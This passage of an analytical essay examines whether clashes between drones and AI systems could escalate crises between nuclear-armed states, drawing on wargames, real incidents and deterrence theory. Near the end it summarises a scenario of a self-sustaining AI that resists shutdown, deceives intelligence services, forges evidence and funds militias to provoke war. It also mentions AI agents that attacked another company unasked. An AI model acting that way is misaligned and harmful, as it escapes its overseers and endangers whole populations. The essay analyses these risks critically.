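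The response also depends on whether the attack hit people. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether having a crew aboard explains this kind of difference.

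He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played American planners who had 30 minutes to recommend a response after Katunia, a fictional state, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same.

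All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and an army colonel on one of them said "The gloves are off." None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a strike. One of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and some players joked about sending Katunia a bill. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher state of alert and a show of force.

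Seven teams are too few for much statistical inference, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. But if three of them would have chosen strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that all three would be assigned to the crewed games. He also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued or captured. The officers therefore seem to have been reacting to an attack on people and not only to deaths.

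Nearly all the players were thinking about one unarmed aircraft, and no opposing team answered their moves. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to weaken this restraint, and to do so sooner in countries with few drones. One of his drone teams threatened to use force after the next attack and planned to send fighter jets with future drone flights, which would have put pilots within range of the same missiles. The participants were also American, so the results are weaker evidence about how Chinese officers would react.

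Restraint after a loss may encourage more attacks. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's aircraft when it was a drone. He later argued, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, that drones make clashes more frequent but generally less intense. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force. If two crewed aircraft are shot down in a year and each loss has a 50% chance of provoking a strike, the expected number of strikes is one. If drones replace those aircraft and 20 are shot down, each with a 5% chance of provoking a strike, the expected number is still one.

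The experiment has a larger limitation when applied to Johnson's scenario. Lin-Greenberg varied what the victim lost, but Katunian forces fired the missile in both versions, so his results can't show whether a government would be more forgiving of an attack carried out by a machine.

### Facing a rival's unknown software

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that its researchers ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. The players led Green State, which had a small ally, against Purple State. Both states had nuclear weapons. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple used AI in its military and government. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script that became steadily more violent.

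In the first round, before any shooting, the overall strength of the responses didn't differ significantly between the groups. But the players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest signals ten times, compared with four times in the other group. The players who didn't know chose moderate pressure more often (60% of their choices, compared with 36%) and used diplomacy more. They wanted to test what Purple could do and to reach the people behind the software.

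By the third round, Purple had attacked radars, airfields and ports in Green's own territory. The players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional attack, which they called "escalating to de-escalate". This difference was statistically significant. The groups' estimates of the nuclear risk did not differ significantly, so the less informed players hit harder without, on average, clearly expecting a more dangerous reply.

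CSIS made about six main comparisons between the groups, and only the strength of the final response differed significantly. That difference is weak evidence, because even if AI knowledge had no effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time. With only 29 players, the lack of a difference in nuclear risk is also weak evidence. The players never faced an attack that a machine might have launched by itself, so they didn't have to decide whether anybody had ordered it.

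CSIS concludes that AI's presence alone doesn't make a crisis more dangerous, because people look for ways to slow events down and senior leaders are unlikely to hand every decision to an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly objects that most arguments in this field rely on strong negative assumptions about uncertainty. The diplomacy in the first round supports that objection, since a government that doesn't understand its rival's machines may become more careful. But a distress-signal chain requires only that somebody delegated one decision to a drone before the crisis began.

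Players did delegate decisions to machines in an earlier wargame, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They could set their systems to different degrees of autonomy in a conventional conflict, and they used these settings to show resolve and commitment, much as Sacks later proposed. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a conflict.

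Together, these results mean that a player who tries to look determined by giving a machine more freedom to fire also gives up some of the time in which people could stop the fighting. The opponent can't be sure whether the change is a signal or preparation for an attack.

But this was a single game, and RAND calls the study exploratory. It can show that experienced people might use autonomy in this way and regret the result, but not how often that would happen or whether the same players would have escalated anyway with slower, crewed forces. The people who run such a game also decide how the machines behave, so escalation at machine speed may partly reflect their rules. Lin-Greenberg's design is stronger because he repeated the scenario and changed only the aircraft.

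### Five real cases

Governments have faced several of these situations outside wargames. In each case below, a machine crossed a border or was lost, and at least one side had nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies.

| Case | Time available | Response | Could a machine have answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China seizes a US underwater glider, December 2016 | Five days until its return | Radio calls and a diplomatic protest | No, the glider was unarmed |
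| Iran shoots down a US Global Hawk, June 2019 | About a day until the planned strike | A strike ordered and cancelled, then a cyberattack | No, the drone was unarmed and people controlled the strike |
| An Indian missile lands in Pakistan, March 2022 | About seven minutes of flight, then days | Tracking, then a protest | Air defences might have fired at the missile; no automatic counterattack is known |
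| India and Pakistan exchange drones, May 2025 | Minutes for air defences, days for governments | Air defence, then strikes on radars and air bases | Yes, in air defence; governments chose the larger strikes |
| Russian drones enter Poland, September 2025 | About seven hours | Jets shot some down; Poland called for NATO consultations | In defence only, and pilots were involved |

The glider was the easiest case. The American survey ship that had launched it was close enough to watch a Chinese crew lift it out of the water and ask for it back by radio, so nobody had to work out who was responsible. China said it had picked up an unidentified device to protect passing ships, which was hard to believe but gave both governments a way to end the dispute.

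The loss of the Global Hawk was more serious, and The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war. President Trump gave the same reason, telling reporters that a pilot aboard would have made "a big, big difference". He also suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" might have fired the missile by mistake, although Iran's Revolutionary Guards had openly claimed the attack. A leader who doesn't want a war can use doubt about whether an attack was ordered as a reason to wait, even when there is little basis for that doubt. Uncertainty about machines could sometimes give leaders a similar reason to wait.

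Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed one American contractor. Within two days the United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it held responsible, and within a week of the rocket attack it killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. Other events came between the two strikes, including an assault on the American embassy in Baghdad. Still, Lin-Greenberg's theory would predict this contrast with the American response to losing the $130 million drone.

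The best real test of the "malfunction" explanation came on 9 March 2022, when an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anybody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it for about seven minutes, too little time for a government to consult its advisers. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found they had not followed procedure.

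The explanation was therefore roughly right about intent but misleading about the cause. Pakistan complained about the delay and asked for a joint investigation, but it didn't retaliate. It could see by then that the missile had carried no warhead, and the two countries weren't fighting at the time.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 fits less well with the idea that drones keep conflicts small. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India responded with air strikes on 7 May. Over the next few days, each country accused the other of sending many drones. India reported 300 to 400 in one night, and Pakistan said it had brought down 77 Indian drones by 9 May. Pakistan's defence minister denied one of the attacks that India reported. By 10 May the two sides were striking each other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

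Drones weren't the main reason for this escalation, because the first strikes had already killed people and both countries had lost aircraft or claimed to have shot them down. But using drones didn't keep the exchange at a low level either. India used the Harop, an Israeli-made drone that can home in on radar emissions or attack under an operator's control. In the first mode, one machine's signal leads directly to another machine's attack. It isn't clear which mode India used, but governments ordered the strikes on air bases, so this link can't explain them.

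About 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, and conflicting explanations appeared within days. The Polish government called the incursion deliberate, while Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake. Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. Accounts online blamed Ukraine, claiming it wanted to draw NATO into the war. The physical damage was also hard to attribute. Early reports said a drone had wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki, but a missile from a Polish jet had probably done it.

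Polish and Dutch jets shot down several of the drones, and NATO then sent more aircraft to its eastern border. Poland and its allies could take these measures before settling the argument because they made sense whether the incursion was deliberate or accidental. A retaliatory strike on the launch sites would have made sense only if the incursion was deliberate.

In these cases, states tended to show restraint, but the cases aren't a random sample of crises, and the attacks on uncrewed vehicles killed nobody. People also made every known decision to retaliate, so the cases are weak evidence about how machines would respond.

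### When the machines hit a crewed ship

Restraint after the loss of a machine matters most at the start of Johnson's story. The experiments and the real cases suggest that if the American carrier group had sunk one of the AUVs, a person reviewing the loss might well have settled for a protest, at least in peacetime. An automatic response to the AUVs' distress signal would take the decision away from that person at the stage when they were most likely to hold back.

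The carrier differs because it has about 5,000 people aboard. Lin-Greenberg's teams chose strikes after four deaths, and his survey suggests that an attack on people would provoke a stronger response even if nobody died. The teams also tried to limit their strikes. One chose a single missile battery, and another chose hangars where it expected few casualties. The Pentagon in Johnson's story reasons similarly when it plans a limited raid on Yulin, so this step is one of the more believable parts of the scenario.

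Deaths alone don't determine the response, however. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said that its pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian one. The United States accepted the explanation and didn't retaliate, although Iraq never let American investigators interview the pilot.

Eleven months later, the frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine in the same waters. The explosion nearly sank the ship and injured ten sailors but killed no one. A mine explodes under whatever sets it off, so nobody had selected that frigate as a target. American divers found other mines nearby with serial numbers that matched a batch captured from an Iranian vessel. Four days after the explosion, US forces destroyed two Iranian oil platforms that they said had military uses and sank or crippled several Iranian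 ships. In the *Oil Platforms* case, the International Court of Justice later called the evidence that Iran was responsible for the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

More people died on the *Stark* than on the *Roberts*, but the United States responded more strongly to the damage to the *Roberts*. It was leaning towards Iraq in the Iran-Iraq War, so it had reason to believe an Iraqi apology. It was hostile to Iran and didn't ask whether an Iranian had chosen the *Roberts* in particular. It retaliated against Iran even though an automatic weapon had done the damage.

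In 1988, after an Iranian mine damaged an American frigate, American officials took four days to trace the mine and choose their targets. China would be in Iran's position if its drones disabled an American carrier during an invasion of Taiwan. A rival is therefore likely to treat an attack by machines as an act of the state when it hits a crewed warship in a war, but much less likely to when it destroys a drone in peacetime. People would probably decide how to answer the carrier attack, and would take hours or days. A pause like the one in 1988 would give Beijing time to explain itself, but Washington would have little reason to believe the explanation.

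## What such cascades mean for crisis stability between nuclear-armed states

A government that can always retaliate has little reason to use nuclear weapons first. The last of the five claims is that fighting among machines could remove that ability, or seem to, and so draw nuclear forces into a conventional war.

### When waiting looks worse than striking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling called this danger the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same about him.

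Two nuclear-armed governments can be in the same position. Suppose that peace costs a government nothing, that being struck first costs it 100, and that striking first costs it 60, because the enemy would have fewer weapons left for its reply. If the government puts the chance of an enemy attack at p, waiting has an expected cost of 100p. Striking first is cheaper when

100p > 60

so the government strikes once it thinks an attack more than 60% likely. If striking first cost only 40, it would strike at 40%.

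A state is more likely to strike first if it thinks its opponent might attack out of fear. Suppose Blue will strike if it thinks the chance of a Red attack is above 60%. Blue thinks there is a 30% chance that Red has already decided to attack, which alone isn't enough to make Blue strike. But Blue also thinks that if Red hasn't decided to attack, there is a 50% chance that it will do so out of fear of Blue. That raises the total chance to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%, so Blue strikes, even if Red never planned to attack.

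Second-strike capability prevents this by making a first strike almost as damaging to the attacker as being struck first. If Red's submarines are safe, Blue might suffer 98 by striking first, compared with 100 if Red struck first, so Blue would have to be more than 98% sure of an attack before striking. Blue is safer when Red's weapons are safe, because Red then has less reason to expect a strike from Blue.

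A cascade can bring a government closer to its threshold in several ways. A swarm that cripples a carrier looks like the start of a larger attack, which raises p. If the fighting destroys some of the enemy's radars or missile launchers, the enemy's reply would be weaker. That reduces the expected loss from striking first and so lowers the threshold. The threshold also falls if waiting means losing a conventional war. If a government expects a loss of 20 from that defeat even without a nuclear attack, the threshold in the first example falls from 60% to 50%. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists the wish to avoid conventional defeat among the reasons a state might use nuclear weapons first.

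No government has such numbers, and the calculation leaves out the stigma of using nuclear weapons. It also fits only part of Johnson's story. China's conventional strikes on American forces in Japan and Guam seem motivated by fear of what is coming next. But the nuclear explosion off Hawaii does little to protect Chinese submarines, so it makes no sense as a first strike. China sets it off to frighten Washington into stopping, and explaining that requires a different theory.

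### Two readings of the stability–instability paradox

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the stability–instability paradox its classic form in the 1960s. He argued that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable it is at lower levels of violence, because neither side expects a small war to become an all-out one. The British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart had made a similar observation about the hydrogen bomb in 1954.

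Johnson contrasts two explanations of why small wars become more likely. Under the red-line model, leaders think they can safely seize an island, for example, because the nuclear stalemate will make both sides stop before the fighting goes nuclear. Under the brinkmanship model, leaders press a small conflict because it might get out of hand, using the shared danger to win concessions. Schelling compared brinkmanship to two climbers roped together on a mountain. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

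If the red-line model is right, there is a negligible risk that a small conflict will lead to all-out nuclear war, but under the brinkmanship model, which Johnson favours, every such conflict carries a risk that nobody can remove.

History can't settle the matter, because nuclear-armed states have rarely fought each other directly. The clearest cases are the Soviet-Chinese border clashes of 1969 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025. None led to nuclear use, which seems to favour the red-line model, but four cases are too few to rule out an alarmingly high risk. If each had carried a 10% risk of nuclear use, there would still have been a 66% chance that none would lead to it.

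Johnson's distress-signal scenario only partly fits the brinkmanship model he prefers. Before the explosion off Hawaii, no government in the scenario clearly uses the risk of nuclear war as leverage. President Xi invades because he is ailing and wants a legacy, the drones attack without anyone's approval, and the Pentagon tries to keep its raid small. The war grows through accident and misreading, which matches the model's prediction that small wars are dangerous but not its explanation of why leaders start them.

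Even the nuclear explosion could fit the red-line model. Snyder expected states in a nuclear stalemate to be "less inhibited about the limited use of nuclear weapons", since they would trust the stalemate to prevent anything larger. The story has a single explosion at high altitude and ends without an all-out exchange, as that theory would lead one to expect.

Johnson makes a better argument with a comparison from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In a game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes wouldn't make the game safer, because the drivers would go faster to frighten each other just as much. Johnson expects AI in nuclear command systems to have the same effect. If better warning makes a crisis safer, governments will take more risks until it is as frightening as before. This is plausible, but Johnson doesn't test it by comparing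 how boldly states behaved before and after their warning systems improved.

Automatic responses to distress signals would be dangerous under either model. A government that believed in the ceiling might give its drones more freedom because it thought a clash between machines was safe. A government that practised brinkmanship might do the same to exploit the danger of such a clash.

### Alerts that push each other up

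A crisis can escalate without either side firing. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the American political scientist Paul Bracken argued that the warning and alert systems of the United States and the Soviet Union were so closely connected that they worked almost like a single system. Each side watched the other's forces, so when one took a precaution, the other saw a warning. The other side would then take its own precautions, which the first would see as a new warning. Bracken compared this to the mobilisations of 1914.

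A threat report from an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) could start such a cascade. Suppose a Chinese AUV reports an American attack submarine near Hainan, and China sends its missile submarines to sea so that the Americans can't catch them in port. American satellites then photograph empty berths, as they would before a Chinese nuclear attack. Washington puts its bombers on alert, and China notices. Every step after the first is a sensible precaution based on accurate information, even though the AUV may have mistaken a fishing boat for a submarine.

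Alerts are also harder to reverse than to start. The government that stands down first is vulnerable if it has misjudged the other, so both may stay on high alert for days after the original report turns out to be false.

Johnson's other Taiwan scenario is similar, with AI systems advising each side. At 6:30 a.m., a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. At 7:20 the American system interprets cyberattacks and movements of Chinese missile launchers as a serious threat and recommends a show of force. The White House authorises a bomber flight over the strait at 7:25. At 7:35 the Chinese system reports a rise in American military communications, and at 7:45 it recommends a limited conventional strike. By 7:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. The sequence takes 85 minutes, and much of what each system treats as a threat is the other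 side's reaction.

The Cold War offers less support for Bracken's theory than might be expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American bombers and missiles went to the second-highest level of alert, but the Soviet Union didn't match this with its own long-range nuclear forces. It didn't match an American alert during the 1973 Middle East war either. In November 1983 some Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer, but NATO didn't respond with an alert of its own. In each case one side declined to respond, which was enough to stop alert levels from rising further. People made those choices, with hours or days to consider them. A rule that automatically raised readiness whenever the rival did would remove the option of not responding.

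The danger also varies with how quickly a state can launch. The United States and Russia keep missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning. China and India usually store their warheads apart from the launchers in peacetime, and SIPRI expects the resulting delay to reduce the risk of launching by mistake. In a crisis, however, they would have to bring warheads and launchers together to be ready, and rivals who saw this could easily take it as preparation for an attack.

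### Conventional attacks that reach nuclear forces

In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen explained how a conventional war could threaten nuclear forces without anybody intending it. According to the summary in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021), Posen blamed offensive military plans, the confusion of war, and the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

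Posen was writing about northern Europe in the 1980s. The US Navy planned to send attack submarines into the waters near northern Russia early in a war to hunt Soviet missile submarines with conventional torpedoes. The navy hoped this would pressure Moscow to end the war. But each submarine sunk would have reduced the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Soviet leaders might then have had to choose between using their remaining missiles and losing them, even though the United States had not fired a nuclear weapon.

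An attack aimed only at conventional forces can also create this problem. Yulin serves attack submarines and surface warships too, so an American planner would have ordinary military reasons to bomb it. The radio stations that send orders to missile submarines can usually reach attack submarines as well. Writers on nuclear strategy call this overlap "entanglement". SIPRI also lists American satellites that watch for both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers, which can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. The US Air Force designed the B-21 in Johnson's story to carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, so a Chinese officer who detected it could not tell which kind was on board.

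Ukraine's drone attacks on Russia are close to a real test of Posen's theory. In 2024 Ukrainian drones hit Russian radars that give early warning of nuclear attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and attacked several bases for nuclear-capable long-range bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia had changed its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to include drones among the aerial attacks that might justify nuclear use, and SIPRI links this change to Russian worries about Ukrainian drones. Yet Russia responded with conventional missiles and drones.

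Russia's restraint shows that a state can lose part of its nuclear forces to a conventional attack without using the rest. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow didn't have to fear that a nuclear first strike would follow. The attacks also left Russia's missile submarines and underground missiles untouched. An American attack on Yulin would differ in both respects.

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and SIPRI thinks such a promise may make a state less inclined to escalate. In the Taiwan scenario, China breaks this promise for reasons that aren't explained. One possible reason is an exception for conventional attacks on its nuclear forces, which Chinese strategists have debated but the government has never officially adopted. This uncertainty could deter an American attack if Washington took it seriously, but planners who took the promise literally could wrongly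 assume they could bomb Yulin safely.

### Why submarines matter most

An attacker can photograph a missile silo and sometimes track a mobile launcher from the air. Finding a launcher isn't enough, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, send the positions to its weapons and hit them all before they moved. A submarine at sea is even harder to target, because the attacker usually doesn't know where to start looking.

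Small fleets gain less from this than large ones. China has about six missile submarines, with perhaps two at sea on an ordinary day. The United States has 14, with perhaps eight at sea. The table gives the chance that an attacker would destroy every submarine at sea, assuming that it had the same chance of finding and sinking each one and that these chances were independent.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Two at sea | Eight at sea |
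|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | Less than 0.001% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% |

An improvement in detection that would barely affect the United States could therefore leave China with a serious problem. It is optimistic, though, to assume that each submarine's chance of being detected is independent of the others'. If one new sensor made every submarine of the same type audible, the whole fleet would become vulnerable at once, and having more boats would help much less.

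Underwater drones add to the uncertainty because outsiders can't easily tell what they are for. The glider that China seized in 2016 was measuring water temperature and salinity, among other things. Oceanographers use these measurements, and so do sonar operators, since temperature and salinity affect how sound travels and therefore where a submarine can hide. A Chinese admiral who found a dozen such gliders off Hainan would have reason to suspect that the Americans were hunting for submarines, even if they were only improving their forecasts.

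This makes the approaches to a submarine base perhaps the worst place for an automatic response to a distress signal. Suppose an American AUV off Hainan reports that a Chinese ship is attacking it, and armed American drones arrive to protect it. The drones are there to defend a vehicle worth a few million dollars, but to Chinese commanders at the Yulin base, it looks as if the United States has been using the AUV to find missile submarines and has now sent weapons to attack them.

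### Can drones find the submarines?

Submarines have to leave from known bases and often pass through narrow waters, so an enemy can place sensors there in advance. Horowitz mentions the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain as a likely place to detect submarines in transit. Software can also help people choose where to search and pick out faint signals from noise. Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme, collected data about the sea and tried to train software to track better than people can.

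Narrow waters matter because watching them takes far fewer drones than watching open sea. Suppose a drone can detect a quiet submarine 5 kilometres away, a figure invented for illustration. It then covers about 79 square kilometres. Watching the whole South China Sea at once, about 3.5 million square kilometres, would take roughly 45,000 drones. A line across the Luzon Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide, would take only 25.

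The sceptics reply that detecting a submarine once is not enough to sink it. If it moves away at 10 kilometres per hour, it could be anywhere within 11,000 square kilometres after six hours, and covering that area would take about 140 of the same drones. An underwater glider moves at about one kilometre per hour, too slowly to follow it, while a faster drone makes more noise and drains its battery sooner. The detection report also has to arrive while it is still useful, over acoustic links that are slow and short-ranged.

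Horowitz doubts that drones and sensors will make the sea transparent enough to threaten missile submarines. Even for British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known chokepoints, he thinks an enemy would need so many sensors that it would first need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. China's submarines might also never need to cross one of those chokepoints, the Luzon Strait, because American officials believe China's newest submarine-launched missile can reach parts of the continental United States from waters near the Chinese coast.

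SIPRI takes a middle position, expecting the most important retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive in the near term, while smaller arsenals may become more vulnerable. The sceptics have the stronger case for now, because their objections rest on physical limits that software can't remove. But they have to assume that batteries and communications will improve slowly, and Horowitz acknowledges that faster progress would increase the risk.

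Crisis stability depends as much on what leaders believe as on what the drones can do. During the Cold War, American microphones on the seabed tracked Soviet submarines for years before Moscow learned, partly from its American spy John Walker, how noisy the submarines were. Until then, Soviet leaders had no reason to panic about the problem. Today a government might make the opposite mistake, believing exaggerated claims about AI and fearing for submarines that are safe. Its rival couldn't reassure it without revealing how well its own sensors work.

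### Politics and the fear of losing control

Some scholars think this discussion overstates the role of technology. Caitlin Talmadge, in *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), argued that new weapons are often less a cause of escalation than a tool for leaders who already want to risk it. The American plan to hunt Soviet missile submarines fits her view, because the navy chose that strategy and better sensors made it easier to carry out.

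Washington's relations with Iraq and Iran explain its different responses to the attacks on the *Stark* and the *Samuel B. Roberts* much better than the weapons do. China and the United States could probably keep a clash between drones from leading to war if both wanted to avoid one, but a ban on drones wouldn't stop either country from starting a war it wanted.

But political aims can't explain everything in a crisis where leaders don't know each other's aims. Johnson suggested in 2021 that technology affects war mainly by changing what leaders believe about the balance of power. That is a smaller role than many warnings give technology, but it's enough to make the submarine problem real. A Chinese leader with modest aims might still act rashly if he thought he was losing his ability to retaliate.

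Another reply is that leaders will keep machines away from the most dangerous decisions because they fear losing control. Horowitz observes that many predictions of disaster require governments to act against their obvious interests. Leaders want to keep their options open in a war, and officers want weapons that work and act only as directed. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

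These commitments cover only the nuclear launch itself, so a government could still put an armed drone near a missile submarine and let the drone respond to a distress signal. Leaders may be extremely cautious with nuclear weapons but much less so with conventional ones, because they don't expect the two to be connected.

Horowitz theorizes that states will take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces when they have little confidence in their second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its leaders and missiles within minutes may accept a faster but less reliable system, which a state sure of its ability to retaliate doesn't need. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to automate. He also connects Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon underwater drone, with its conventional weakness compared with the United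 States.

He also expects the risk to change over time. When a technology is new, people tend to expect too much of it and miss its errors. After some accidents they may trust it too little, and they learn what it can do only with experience. The risk would be greatest when a nervous government has a new system that its officers still trust too much.

Horowitz says there is too little evidence to test any of this. If his theory is right, though, the effect could reinforce itself. Drones that seem to threaten submarines would lower a government's confidence in its ability to retaliate, the government would automate more of its forces in response, and its rival would then have more reason to fear an accident. The theory also applies to China, which may go from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, according to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. Washington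 dislikes this growth, but under the theory it has a reassuring side, since a China that felt sure it could retaliate would have less reason to automate retaliation.

### Automated nuclear threats

A government could also automate its nuclear weapons to make its threats more believable. A leader's nuclear threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would invite his own country's destruction. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of that risk, unless it was also programmed to factor it in. The government would be like a driver in a game of Chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window, so that he can no longer swerve and the other driver has to.

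The nearest historical example is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. It was a defensive system meant to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership, it would pass the authority to launch to officers in a protected bunker, so a person would still make the decision.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) asked whether automation could make an offensive threat work. An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), described the experiment and its results in detail. British participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. They then read that Russia had explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some cases people would decide whether to launch, while in others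 AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

In a survey of 800 members of the public, participants rated Russian nuclear use as about 12 percentage points more likely when the threat was automated. The share who strongly opposed crossing Russia's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording and omitted the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

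The political scientists then put the milder version to 117 members of the British parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

| MPs' average answer | Vague threat | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Willingness to back down, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
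| Chance that Russia would use one by accident | Not given | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, yet they didn't think Russia was significantly more likely to carry out the threat. In their article for a general audience, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automation made the threats more credible, which is true of the public but not of the MPs.

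This result is hard to reconcile with Schelling's calculation, in which two threats with the same probability should lead to the same choice. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have expected voters to forgive them more easily for giving in to a computer. Either would help a government that wanted to bully its neighbours. But the difference on the seven-point scale is small, 0.18 points before rounding, and MPs taking a survey don't have to justify their choice to Estonia.

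The results also weaken the idea that fear of losing control will restrain governments. Members of the public in the first survey thought accidental use about 13 points more likely with automation, while the MPs saw no significant difference. If the people who make such decisions don't think automation adds to the danger, they won't fear it much. The MPs were judging Russia's system, however, and might worry more about one of their own.

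In the experiment, British intelligence confirms that the automatic system is switched on. A real government would find this hard to prove, and an enemy that doubted it would have less reason to back down. If such a system existed, it would connect conventional fighting directly to nuclear use. A drone that attacked Russian troops after a distress signal might look like a NATO missile to the warning system, and the software would launch a nuclear weapon without anyone in Moscow or London deciding to use one. There is no public evidence that any state has built such a system.

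### A third party

The false alarms discussed so far have mostly come from the two rivals' own machines. Cold War strategists also worried about catalytic war, in which a third party deliberately sets two nuclear powers against each other. They mainly feared that a small nuclear state might provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which never happened.

Johnson argued in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, that digital technology has made it more plausible for a third party to provoke a nuclear war between two rivals. The third party no longer needs a nuclear weapon if it can forge evidence of a threat. It could attack both rivals' computers and make each blame the other, or flood social media with false satellite images of missile launchers on the move. In 2016 a false news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan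 with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister believed it and replied on Twitter that his country was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry denied the story, and the incident did not escalate further.

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) asks what would happen if the third party were an AI system that earned money to pay for its own computing and kept itself running without human help. Such a system would be hard to shut down. If it were seeking more computing power and two governments were about to regulate the data centres it depended on, it could benefit from a crisis between them that distracted them, even if war was not its aim.

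In one of Panda's examples, such a system poses online as a human analyst of a country's missiles. It publishes accurate work until a rival's intelligence service trusts it, then posts false evidence during a crisis that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. In other examples, it forges messages between the two governments or pays a militia to start fighting on a disputed border. Even if investigators found the AI system, the government under attack might assume its rival controlled it.

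Panda presents this as a plausible problem for the near future but gives no example of an AI system that has tried it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are some evidence that AI systems can do harmful things nobody asked for, but they depended on the company's computers and stopped when their runs ended or staff shut them down. His scenarios require an AI system that can support itself, stay hidden and deceive a professional intelligence service at exactly the right moment. A human group with the same aim would face most of the same obstacles.

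Forging an AUV's threat report could be easier than most of Panda's methods, because the forger would have to fool only a program. The forged report could start a clash between drones, but the clash would become a nuclear war only if people escalated it. How likely they would be to do that depends on how secure both arsenals are. A clash that raised a government's estimate of the chance of an attack from 30% to 65% would be enough to cause a first strike in Schelling's example if the threshold for striking were 60%, but not if secure submarines on the other side kept the threshold at 98%.

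## Whether leaders and their advisers would stop the escalation

After the drones cripple the carrier in Johnson's distress-signal story, people order every strike that leads to the nuclear explosion, and any of them could have refused. Whether real leaders would refuse depends on how long they have to decide and how much they trust the software they use to interpret the crisis.

### Two AI advisers and three approvals

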